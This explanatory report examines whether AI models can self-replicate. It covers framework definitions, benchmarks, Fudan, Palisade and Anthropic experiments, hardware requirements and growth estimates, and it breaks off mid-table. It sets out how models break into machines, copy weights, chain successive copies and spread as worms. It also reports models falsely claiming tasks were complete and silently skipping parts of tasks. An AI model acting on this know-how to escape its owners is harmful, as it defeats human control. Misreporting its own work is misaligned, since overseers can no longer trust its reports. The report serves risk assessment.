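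Version 1 of OpenAI's framework tracked self-replication as part of a broader category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split that category into three. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category. Both long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation, became research categories because OpenAI considered their threat models not yet mature enough.

OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five conditions:

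- There is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm would be new, in the sense that nobody could cause it in the same way without frontier AI.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI had a reasonable case in April 2025 that self-replication does not cause severe harm by itself and is not new. At the time, no one had published a test in which a model broke into a machine, copied itself there, and had the copy do the same. A September 2025 study, described by Live Science, similarly argued that an AI's autonomy, objectives and access to tools matter far more than whether it can start another copy of itself.

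Palisade has since published one, so the condition about measurement is now easier to meet. Whether self-replication meets the condition about remedies depends on whether people could recall the copies. It meets that condition better than most abilities if Ladish is right that a recall might require shutting down much of the internet, but not if owners could find and wipe the copies within days.

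Specialists disagreed about the change from the start. Fortune (2025) reported that some praised the new framework for emphasizing autonomous replication more, while Air and colleagues read it in nearly the opposite way. Both readings have some basis, since OpenAI gave the ability its own name and definition and promised to study it, but stopped using it to decide on releases. Under the earlier framework, according to Fortune, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk".

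*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, also welcomes the research categories, but its author worries that models will undermine OpenAI's safeguards and that this might be hard to notice. The author also wanted stronger principles, such as making it very hard even for OpenAI's staff to download model weights.

Other critics reject the demand for a mature threat model. They argue that if a company waits until it can describe the harm in detail, it will be prepared only for attacks it has already imagined. This is especially a problem for self-replication, because the harm depends on what the AI does after it has spread, and an AI better at planning than its developers might do something they had not thought of. A threshold based on the ability to self-replicate would not require anyone to predict what the AI would do next.

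The drawback of such a threshold is false alarms. A small model that can copy itself onto an unprotected server may pose little danger, and a rule that treated it like a frontier model would waste effort and credibility. A company could avoid this by setting the threshold at copying onto well-defended machines, or at making copies that survive attempts to remove them. Such a threshold would be closer to what people worry about, but harder to test safely.

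OpenAI has already returned to part of the problem in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. The examples for the highest tier include a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". That comes close to autonomous replication and adaptation, but OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and expects that they may change substantially.

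In August 2026 OpenAI announced plans for a larger revision of its Preparedness Framework, because signs from its upcoming models had convinced it that it needed a broader approach. It plans to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and release.

Even without a revision, OpenAI's existing framework covers much of the scenario under another category. Its definition of autonomous replication excludes cases that also rely on an ability in a tracked category, such as hacking, so a model that reached outside servers by breaking into them would count mainly as a cybersecurity risk. In September, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, at which the framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

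## Whether an AI can complete every step

Existing models can complete every step of self-replication when the target is easy. They can break into a machine made deliberately vulnerable, copy a model's weights onto it and start a working copy, and some copies have gone on to do the same to another machine. The published tests don't establish that models could do this against well-defended networks, or find suitable machines by themselves.

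Researchers first tested the necessary skills separately. They then asked AI systems to copy themselves onto machines the systems could already access. In 2026, researchers added the step of breaking into the machine.

### Testing the skills separately

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files. The researchers meant all 12 to be easier than autonomous replication and adaptation, so they expected any system capable of that to solve most or all of them.

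The four agents completed their assigned task in 9 of the 48 runs. All of them found a password, and some made a phone call or looked up facts online. None completed any of the other eight tasks, which included the three closest to self-replication: setting up an open-weight model on a rented server, writing a new agent, and making an agent restart automatically after a failure.

The agents often had plausible plans and carried out many individual steps, but they didn't recover well when something went wrong. They repeated commands that had already failed, invented results and lost track of their own login details. One agent, trying to make sure it would always restart, wrote a command that would have shut it down if its software had been running on that machine.

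Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate and adapt, but warned that their tests could not rule this out for the next generation of models. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an early version, a small sign of how easily the results could change. OpenAI's additional training had aimed to make the model more helpful and harmless, not better at these tasks.

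*RepliBench*, which the AI Security Institute released in April 2025, applied the same idea on a larger scale. The institute divided the four abilities it considers necessary, from obtaining weights to keeping access to new machines, into 20 families of tasks. Its announcement gives 86 individual tasks in one place and 65 in another. The institute ran all the tests in isolated environments and simulated outside services where possible.

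The institute tested seven leading models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when the institute used only the hardest version of each task. These scores count a task as solved if at least one of ten tries succeeds. That standard is generous, since a model that succeeds on 7% of its tries has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. It is a fair test if failures have no consequences, but much less so if one failed attempt would alert the owner of the machine.

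The models did best on tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as using cloud providers' websites. They struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get weights past realistic defences. All of them failed a test that required passing an identity check.

The scores could understate what the models could do if they tried. Models sometimes said they had completed a task when they had done nothing, refused to continue after noticing that their surroundings were simulated, or skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious.

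The AI Security Institute has since used 11 of the 20 families to measure progress over time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. This is good evidence of improvement because the institute compared models from different years on the same tasks.

However, the 60% is a success rate on simplified, separate tasks, not the probability that a model could replicate. The models were still weakest at the later stages, setting up copies on new machines and keeping access to them. The institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

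### Why passing every part does not prove the whole

The steps of self-replication, like the scenario's seven premises, must all succeed. A model that completes each of eight steps 60% of the time, with one attempt at each, will complete all eight less than 2% of the time. A model that detects its mistakes and retries will do much better. The ability to recover from errors is therefore at least as important as skill at any one step, and short, separate tasks don't test it very well.

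Separate tests also give the model a clean start each time. In a complete run, each step starts from whatever the model left behind in the previous one, such as a half-installed program or a wrong conclusion that the step had worked. Some mistakes cause problems only several steps later, so a test of a single step will miss them.

Even a passing score on one part can be misleading. OpenAI examined its o3-mini model's passing runs on tests related to self-replication and found that the model had silently left major parts of each task undone. Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, a web page about the university's own experiments, quotes this finding.

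In more recent tests at Anthropic, models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but still made mistakes when combining them, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026).

Failing one step doesn't quite prove that a model can't complete the whole process, either. In one set of runs in the study by Air and colleagues, the AI took full control of the target 107 times but completed the login step, which the researchers had listed as coming before full control, only 90 times. In the other cases it had found a way around the login step. So when the AI Security Institute says that a model that fails the institute's component tasks probably can't replicate, this holds only under the institute's own account of what replication requires, as it acknowledges.

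The more direct approach is to ask an AI to do the whole job and see whether a working copy exists at the end.

### Copying to a machine the AI can already use

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, could copy themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). The Llama agent made a working copy of itself in 5 of 10 trials and the Qwen agent in 9 of 10.

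Three months later, the same group extended the experiment to 32 systems and gave each ten trials. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* required a copy to run separately from the original, have the same functions, and respond to requests. The AI had to work out the procedure by itself.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. Larger models generally did better. The success rate was 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters and 70% for one with 123 billion. The group also reported successes on machines with missing software, restricted network access or too little storage.

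Ten trials are too few to measure a low success rate. A system with a 10% success rate has about a 35% chance of failing all ten, so some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may be able to succeed occasionally. Eleven of 32 is therefore closer to a minimum than to an exact count.

These results were surprising because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested models that ranked higher on general benchmarks and found that they had little ability to replicate. In DeepMind's 2024 tests, neither Gemini Pro 1.0 nor Gemini Ultra 1.0 completed any of the tasks.

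The scaffolding may be part of the explanation. Fudan University describes its own as optimised to bring out as much of a model's ability as possible. The March 2025 paper calls the same kind of software generic and says it contains nothing designed for dangerous abilities. Both descriptions could be true, since better general-purpose software would help a model with almost any long task. If so, the companies' low scores were partly due to their test software, not only to the limits of their models.

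The tasks also differed. DeepMind's models had to use a commercial cloud platform and install a small open-weight model there. The Fudan systems had to copy themselves, which is harder in one respect because the copy needs all the functions of the original. But they didn't have to take over anyone's machine, because they copied themselves to a device they already had access to, in practice an isolated compartment on a physical server in the laboratory.

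The Fudan studies therefore support the claim that even a fairly weak model can sometimes set up a complete, working copy of itself once it has somewhere to run the copy. This claim is narrower than the phrase "self-replication" might suggest.

### Whether this crossed a red line

Pan and colleagues wrote that the two systems they tested in 2024 had already passed a "red line", a limit that AI should never cross. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French AI safety centre CeSIA, agreed and called it one of the few red lines that had been relatively clear. But the statements that Fudan University cites place the limit at different points.

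One of them, signed by AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, states that an AI should be incapable of copying or improving itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This limit applies to the ability itself, with no exception for easy targets. The Fudan systems were told to replicate but received no help, so there is a good case that they crossed this line.

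A statement from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, supported by 28 countries, warns of autonomous replication and adaptation "conducted without explicit human approval or permission". Fudan's main experiments didn't test this, since the researchers had asked for the copies. The systems also didn't have to earn money or buy computing power, two of the abilities that Kinniment and colleagues require for autonomous replication and adaptation.

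The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed forbidding even unsuccessful attempts at self-replication, arguing that they indicate unacceptable intent. But an attempt is very weak evidence of intent if a researcher told the AI to make it.

So the Fudan systems probably crossed the line as Bengio, Hinton and Yao worded it, but they did so by doing work that resembles routine system administration. The line was supposed to prevent an AI from spreading to machines against their owners' wishes, and these experiments didn't test whether an AI could do that.

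Pan's later work comes closer. WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (August 2026) described several recent experiments in which models broke into remote computer systems and chose to copy themselves there to gain more resources. The models needed "a little bit of prompting" but no further human help. With the AI-driven worm that spread through an isolated test network, the evidence for breaking in and copying now comes from more than one research group.

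### Breaking in and then copying

The most detailed public numbers come from a study that Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published in May 2026. They ran more than 1,000 experiments in which an AI had to break into a vulnerable machine, transfer a model's weights and scaffolding to it, and start a copy that responded to requests.

The table gives the results against the first target. Some models refused to take part in some runs, so the table includes the success rate with and without the refusals.

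| Model | Model it installed | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
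| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen instead of themselves, so their scores measure only how well they could break in and set up a model. Opus 4.6 might be much harder to set up than Qwen, because it is probably a larger file that needs more chips.

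Leaving out refusals makes sense when the aim is to measure ability. It changes the results most for GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and for Qwen3.5-122B. Refusals don't explain the improvement in Anthropic's models, because Opus 4 never refused but almost always failed.

Chance doesn't explain that improvement either. With 36 runs each, the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. Some other comparisons are less certain. The intervals for Qwen3.5-122B and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B overlap, so the results don't show that the smaller model is better at replicating.

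Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both reached 33%, but these results should also be compared with care because the setups differed. In the Qwen runs, one agent broke in and then handed the copying to a second agent, while a single agent did everything in the Claude and GPT runs. The Qwen models had to manage the handover, but they also got a fresh start halfway through, so it isn't obvious which group this favoured.

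The clearest sign of progress in small models is the improvement from Qwen3.5-35B to its successor, Qwen3.6-35B, which has the same number of parameters. Qwen3.5-35B took full control of the target in 36% of its runs and never produced a working copy. Qwen3.6-35B took control in 81% and produced a copy in 13%. Both ran on a single data-centre chip, so the improvement didn't require more hardware.

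### Setting up the copy was harder than breaking in

Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. The other runs failed because it couldn't set up the model.

The next table shows how many runs reached each stage, again leaving out refusals.

| Model | Runs | Took full control | Got the weights onto the target | Started the copy | Copy responded |
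|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |

All of the improvement in Anthropic's models came in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 usually failed to get the weights onto the target. Six months later, Opus 4.5 transferred them in most runs and usually started the copy, but the copy rarely responded. Opus 4.6 dealt with both problems.

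Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science that the experiment was closer to automated cyber intrusion than to "machine life". Yet the models' skill at intrusion barely changed between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, but they became better at moving large files, installing software and working out why a program wouldn't run.

This affects how easily developers could prevent further progress. A company can train a model to refuse to hack, and can restrict who uses its hacking abilities. It is much harder to withhold the ability to set up software on an unfamiliar machine, because that is ordinary engineering work that customers pay for. The Fudan researchers also found that success at self-replication increased with a model's general ability.

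Qwen3.6-27B failed in 20 of its 48 runs before it had full control of the target and in another 12 afterwards, so breaking in was the larger obstacle even though the target was easy. Qwen3.5-122B failed more often after gaining control (21 runs) than before (17 runs). Fifteen of those 21 runs failed at the handover because the second agent never started.

When the second agent started but still failed, Air and colleagues usually blame timeouts or too little working memory rather than the model's limited ability. This is somewhat generous, because an AI copying itself outside a laboratory would also have to cope with slow transfers and limited memory, so the test should measure these failures too. But they suggest that the models were closer to succeeding than their scores alone indicate.

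The easy targets also affect this comparison, because breaking in could again become the main obstacle on a well-defended machine. The results show that breaking in is not enough, since until recently an AI could do it every time and still almost never replicate.

### Copies that make copies

Air and colleagues tested whether copies could go on to copy themselves. They saved a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B and used it to attack a different target, then repeated this with a copy produced by that second attack.

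The success rate fell from 19% in the first stage to 9% in the second and 6% in the third. The decline came entirely from the steps after the break-in. The AI took full control of the target in 64% of runs in the first stage, 94% in the second and 96% in the third, but a smaller share of those runs led to a working copy each time: 9 of 30 in the first stage, 10 of 107 in the second and 6 of 90 in the third.

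The copied model had the same weights as the original, and so the same underlying ability, but it ran in a different environment. The researchers had set up the first machine, while another AI had set up the machines that later copies ran on, which may have left those copies a less orderly installation to copy from. The new targets may also have made installation harder. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the target changed at every stage.

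Each percentage covers only one stage, starting from a copy that already works, so it is a poor guide to how often the whole chain would succeed. An AI with one attempt at each stage would complete all three about once in 900 tries. It would do far better if it could keep trying, and one working copy can make many attempts.

Refusals also matter more in a chain. The AI refused in none of its 114 runs in the second stage, but in 327 of 421 in the third. Researchers measuring ability can leave out the runs where it refused, but in a real chain, a copy that refuses makes no successor. Only 6 of the 421 third-stage runs (about 1%) produced a successor. Someone who wanted to release a self-replicating AI could train it not to refuse beforehand, so refusals would mainly slow a model that still had its original training.

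In most of these runs, the researchers' software started each new stage. In others, the AI had to start the next stage itself. Qwen3.5-122B produced a responding copy in 2 of 32 such runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, but they show that the process didn't always need the researchers' software to continue.

The chain across Canada, the United States, Finland and India is stronger evidence on this point because Qwen3.6-27B made all three copies from a single prompt, without the researchers restarting it from saved copies. It took about 54 minutes per copy, and the last copy was still fully working when the researchers ended the experiment.

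This was a single completed chain, so it shows that a model can do this but not how reliably. If Qwen3.6-27B had a 33% chance of success at each stage, as it did against the first target, it would complete three stages in a row about once in 27 attempts.

### What the tests left out

The models in the Palisade study completed every step the researchers set, but the researchers had already done part of the work. They chose easy targets, told the models which machines to target, and made sure each machine had enough memory and suitable chips.

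A run also counted as a success as soon as the copy responded to requests, even if an administrator would have deleted it an hour later. Keeping access was one of the models' weaker areas in the AI Security Institute's tests, and the Palisade study provides no evidence that they have improved at it. These omissions also limit Palisade's growth simulator, because it uses success rates from the same easy conditions.

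Other features of the study could have made the models look less capable than they were. Air and colleagues didn't train any model to replicate, and they didn't adapt their software to a particular open-weight model. They point out that the Fudan group got a 70% success rate from a Qwen model with only 32 billion parameters, using simple software and a target the AI could already access. That is higher than the rate at which either Qwen3.5-122B or Qwen3.6-27B turned a break-in into a working copy, although the conditions differed too much for an exact comparison.

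Newer open-weight models have also succeeded in tests by other researchers. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) describes simplified tests, with some security steps removed, in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on a test network in four of five runs, though it installed a smaller model there.

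OpenAI's Astra can break into many well-protected systems, and Opus 4.6 can usually set up a working model once it controls a machine. A model that could do both would have most of the skills needed to replicate on real networks. But Astra's results don't include copying a model, and Opus 4.6 was tested only on an easy target. A model that can break in may still fail to produce a working copy. Opus 4 could break in every time but produced a working copy in only two of 36 runs. Anthropic's models closed most of that gap in nine months, so a similar gap in another model may not last long.

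## Which machines could run a copy

A copied model is useful only on a machine with enough memory to hold it and chips fast enough to run it. The larger the model, the fewer such machines exist. A leading company's best model needs a group of data-centre chips, which are scarce, and their owners monitor how people use them. A model small enough for household devices could run in millions of places, but the small models tested so far make too many mistakes to complete every step of copying themselves onto such devices.

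### Memory and speed

The memory a model needs depends on how many weights it has and how much space each one takes. The Qwen3.5-122B-A10B file that Air and colleagues used has 122 billion weights in 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per weight. At two bytes per weight it would have taken about 244 gigabytes, too much for the two 80-gigabyte chips it ran on. Storing weights less precisely, which engineers call quantisation, makes a model smaller but usually also somewhat worse.

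A model also needs spare memory for the text it is working on. The two chips had about 40 gigabytes left over for this. An agent uses more memory as a task goes on, because its commands and their results are added to the text. Some runs in Palisade's study failed because they had too little working memory, so a machine that can only just hold the weights may be too small for an agent.

The smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran on a single Nvidia A100, a chip released in 2020. A host for a model of this size therefore doesn't need the newest equipment.

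Speed depends largely on how fast a chip can read its memory. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the machine has to read all the weights the model uses for it. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. The "A10B" in the larger Qwen's name means it uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion weights for each token. Such a model writes faster than its size suggests, but the machine still has to hold all the weights, because the next token may need different ones.

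### One ten-millionth of the world's AI chips

A forum post defending *AI 2027* estimates that running a copy of Agent-2 would take only about one ten-millionth of the world's AI chips. The estimate is based on OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power in the story and the number of copies OpenBrain can run.

The arithmetic is right, but the result is an average for a company that runs a huge number of copies together. Companies normally load one set of weights and use it to answer many requests at once, so a million running copies don't need a million sets of weights in memory. An outside host has to hold the full set of weights even to run a single copy.

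If the world had 20 million data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, one ten-millionth of them would be two chips, with 160 gigabytes in total. Agent-2 takes up about three terabytes, so it would need at least 38 such chips, or 19 times the estimate. It would need fewer if the chips had more memory or if the model were quantised, though quantisation would make it somewhat less capable.

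Those 38 chips would need five of the common eight-chip servers, with fast connections between the chips. Someone who owns two or three chips adds to the world's total but couldn't host Agent-2. The number of possible hosts therefore depends on how many organisations have enough chips in one place, which can't be worked out from a share of the world's total.

Agent-2 would have fewer possible hosts than the estimate implies, but each could run more copies. A site with 38 chips could run many copies at once, for the same reason that OpenBrain can. At an average of two chips per copy, it would run about 19.

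Real models may be larger than the fictional one. Nolan reports that some frontier models probably have more than five trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, five trillion would take up five terabytes, which would require 63 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Cloud companies, large firms and some universities own groups of chips this big, so the defence answers the objection that only a handful of AI companies could host such a model. But it doesn't show that an AI could get into one of these owners' systems and use dozens of chips without anyone questioning it.

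### Fifteen television boxes

Ladish suggested that a capable AI might get around the shortage of good chips by spreading its work over several weak machines. Zhou and Freeman tried this at Anthropic, in the study they published in October 2026. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 among them. Each box has four gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole model.

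A language model computes in a fixed series of stages called layers. According to 量子位, each of the 15 boxes ran two layers and passed its result to the next, until the last one produced a token. Together, the boxes cost about $825 and generated 0.39 tokens a second.

The researchers divided up the model and installed it themselves, so the experiment shows that very cheap hardware can run a model of this size, but it doesn't show that an AI could arrange this. The TV boxes were also on one local network. Few homes have 15 of them, so most real groups of boxes would have to communicate over the internet, with a longer delay each time one box passed its result to another.

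A group of 15 boxes running one copy would also be fragile, because every token has to pass through all of them. If each box were online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be online only about 46% of the time. Unplugging one box would stop the copy that was using it. 量子位 writes that this would make no difference to the network, which is true of a large population of copies.

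Zhou and Freeman also estimated what a large network of hijacked devices could support. Their example was Kimwolf, a criminal network that controlled more than two million devices at its peak, many of them cheap TV boxes. At 15 devices per copy, two million devices could hold about 133,000 copies of the model. 量子位 reports that these copies would together produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. At the speed the researchers measured, they would produce only about 52,000 tokens a second, so the higher figure must depend on some further assumption.

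By either figure, two million household devices would have the computing power of a few dozen data-centre chips. An AI would gain about as much computing power by taking over five well-equipped servers as by taking over the whole of Kimwolf. The advantage of household devices is that they are spread among a great many owners, most of whom don't know what their TV box is doing.

The same method would work very badly for a frontier model. Each TV box held about 1.7 billion parameters and took about a sixth of a second to do its share of the work for each token. At that rate, a model with five trillion parameters would need about 2,900 boxes and take around eight minutes to write one token. Ladish's phrase "all compute is food" may apply to small models, but a frontier model would have to become much smaller before it could run on TV boxes.

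### What 0.39 tokens a second allows

A model running at 0.39 tokens a second takes about two and a half seconds to write each token. It writes about 1,400 tokens an hour, or roughly 1,000 English words, and about 34,000 tokens a day.

That might be enough for a short message, but agents write far more than an answer requires, because they also reason about what to do, issue commands, read the results and correct their mistakes. A task requiring 10,000 tokens would take the 15 boxes about seven hours, and one requiring 100,000 would take three days. In Palisade's experiments, which used data-centre chips, a whole replication took 30 to 60 minutes.

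Reading takes time too, although machines usually read text faster than they write it. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) measured both speeds on a small home computer that had four gigabytes of memory and ran a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. It read about 37 tokens a second and wrote about 13. If the TV boxes also read almost three times as fast as they write, they would take about 75 minutes to read an error log of 5,000 tokens.

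A slow agent can still copy itself. A TV box may stay plugged in for years, and a program that needs three days to make a copy can make more than a hundred in a year if nobody interrupts it. But a slow agent is exposed for longer during each attempt, and it would have trouble with time limits, such as a connection that closes while the agent is still writing its next command.

Saxton's model generated text about 33 times as fast as the TV boxes because it was much smaller. Its file took up 768 megabytes, and the computer kept controlling the lights in Saxton's house while the model ran. The model was fast enough, but when Saxton gave it six prompts, its answers failed two of the eight checks he had written in advance.

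The model followed three simple rules about how to answer and worked out that dimming a light "to about a third" meant setting it to 33, but it failed at the easier task of refusing a request. Saxton had listed the three devices it could control and told it to refuse requests for any others. When asked to turn on a garage light that was not on the list, it issued the command anyway. In another answer, it added formatting that the instructions had ruled out.

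Six prompts on one evening are weak evidence, and no devices were connected to the model, so no light could have come on. Still, an agent that tries to use devices that don't exist would soon go wrong in a task with dozens of steps. Saxton concludes that the computing power "is no longer the hard part", which is fair for answering a short request on a cheap computer but not for copying a capable agent.

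The next larger version of Gemma 3, with four billion parameters, might have done better, but it needed about 3.6 gigabytes of memory and the computer had only three free while doing its normal job. To stay hidden, a copy can use only the memory that the machine's normal work leaves free. If it took all the memory, the lights would stop working and the owner would probably investigate.

### Copying across eight devices

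Tests on the TV boxes showed what cheap hardware can run. In other experiments, Zhou and Freeman tested whether an AI could set up a model on unfamiliar devices and spread between them.

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, got Meta's Llama 3.1 8B running on eight of nine types of hardware. 量子位 reports that the hardware included Macs, a small Nvidia board and a computer with a powerful gaming graphics card.

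Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight types of hardware, but that doesn't mean it succeeded on 89% of attempts. When it was tested leaving notes for later copies, it completed the setup task only 45% of the time before it had any notes to read. The test ran for six generations, and the success rate in the later ones ranged from 61% to 84%.

The model's weights never changed, so the improvement came entirely from the written notes. Such notes could help a slow replicator as much as faster chips would. If each attempt took a day and a half and attempts were independent, the replicator would need an average of about 80 hours per working setup at a 45% success rate, and about 43 hours at 84%. The notes would help most when the next device resembled the last one, which is likely among mass-produced TV boxes.

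According to 量子位, the researchers also let Qwen3.5-9B consult Claude Opus 4.8, but this made no difference because complex failures left the small model unable to form useful questions. Access to a more capable model doesn't necessarily make up for a small model's limitations.

To test whether an AI-driven worm could spread, the researchers built an isolated network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. They placed the worm on one machine and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model they tested completed the whole process.

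The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server and directed the copying from there, because the imitation devices were too small to run it. It put a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices, so this was model substitution rather than self-replication.

Turning off the server would also have disabled the arrangement, leaving eight machines running a small model with nothing to direct it. The study's title includes the phrase "without access to a datacenter", but the study's only complete demonstration with an open-weight model relied on a machine much more powerful than the devices the system spread to.

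### What critics said about the study

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, replied the day after the study came out that "fear isn't evidence". Nolan reports three of his objections: the researchers had left access to the target machines open, so the worm needed no password; they had explicitly told the AI programs to spread; and their own test software had launched those programs. Kurtzer called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still failed to support its headline.

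The objection about open access is correct, and Zhou and Freeman had already raised it. They describe their result as an upper bound on real-world success because the machines required no login, so the test provides almost no evidence about breaking in. Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." In the Kimwolf case, however, criminals took over millions of cheap devices without help from a language model, so poor security on such devices is a realistic assumption, even if requiring no login made the test too easy.

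The instruction to spread matters less, because the researchers were testing ability, not propensity.

Kurtzer's point about the test software is stronger, because an AI that needs a person's program to start it hasn't shown that it can keep going alone. Palisade's chain of copies across four countries is better evidence of that ability, but it ran on servers with data-centre chips. No published experiment has shown that degree of independence on cheap household hardware.

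Kurtzer also wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He is right about the first two if self-replication means a model copying itself and hacking means getting past a defence. But the experiments did show some agency. GLM-5.2 had to take a long series of steps to find the other machines and get a model working on each, and the smaller models failed at this under the same generous conditions.

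The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo, who writes for The Register, made objections similar to Kurtzer's. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. These reactions can be reconciled, because the experiments show which parts of a replicator already work but don't demonstrate one that runs on household devices.

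### Capability against the number of hosts

The table lists the hardware each model ran on and what the model managed to do. The tests differ too much to rank the models, but they show a wide range of hardware and results.

| Model | Hardware | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | One home computer with 4 GB of memory | Wrote 13 tokens a second and passed 6 of 8 simple checks |
| Gemma 4 26B | 15 TV boxes with 4 GB each | Wrote 0.39 tokens a second after researchers installed it |
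| Qwen3.6-27B | One data-centre chip | Broke into an easy target and copied itself in 33% of runs, leaving out refusals |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two data-centre chips | Did the same in 19% of runs, leaving out refusals |
| GLM-5.2 | A separate server | Installed a smaller model on all eight devices in 4 of 5 trials |

Qwen3.6-27B is less than a quarter of the size of Qwen3.5-122B and needs less hardware, yet it did at least about as well at copying itself. As small models improve, machines that can now host only a weak model will be able to host a better one.

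Zhou and Freeman expect small models (up to 30 billion parameters) to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. That would remove capability as an obstacle to a household replicator, but hardware would remain one. A model near 30 billion parameters would still need about 15 TV boxes and would generate text very slowly on them. It would run much better on a data-centre chip, but it would then need the same scarce machines as before.

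Gaming computers and recent Macs are far more common than data-centre chips and far faster than TV boxes, and most of them sit in homes where nobody monitors the network. Qwen3.5-9B could already get an eight-billion-parameter model running on such machines. These computers are probably more plausible hosts for a small replicator than the smart ovens and TV boxes in the headlines, although their owners are more likely to notice when the machine becomes hot, noisy and slow.

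An AI could try to avoid the trade-off by keeping a capable model on one well-equipped server and using small devices only for simple work, as in the test with GLM-5.2. But if investigators traced the devices' instructions back to that server and shut it down, only the small models on the devices would be left.

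## How fast the number of copies would grow

In Palisade's simulator, the number of copies doubles in under an hour, whereas Zhou and Freeman expect doubling to take days. After 12 hours, a single copy would have become thousands at Palisade's rate, but there would probably still be only one at Zhou and Freeman's. These estimates depend on inputs that nobody has measured on real networks, above all the time a copy needs to find its next machine.

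### The simplest formula

Suppose every copy keeps trying to make another. Each attempt takes a time T and has a chance p of succeeding, so in each round of attempts the number of copies grows by an average factor of 1 + p. After a time t there have been t/T rounds, and one original has on average become

N = (1 + p)^(t/T)

running copies, including itself.

Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If T is 45 minutes, the middle of that range, 12 hours contain 16 rounds. Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, so each round would multiply the number of copies by 1.81 on average. Over 16 rounds, that gives about 13,000 copies, the figure The Decoder gives for the simulator. The 45 minutes is an inference, but the match suggests the simulator works roughly this way.

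The table applies the same formula to lower success rates from Palisade's tests.

| Success rate | Models with this rate | Copies after 12 hours | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 13,000 | 53 minutes |
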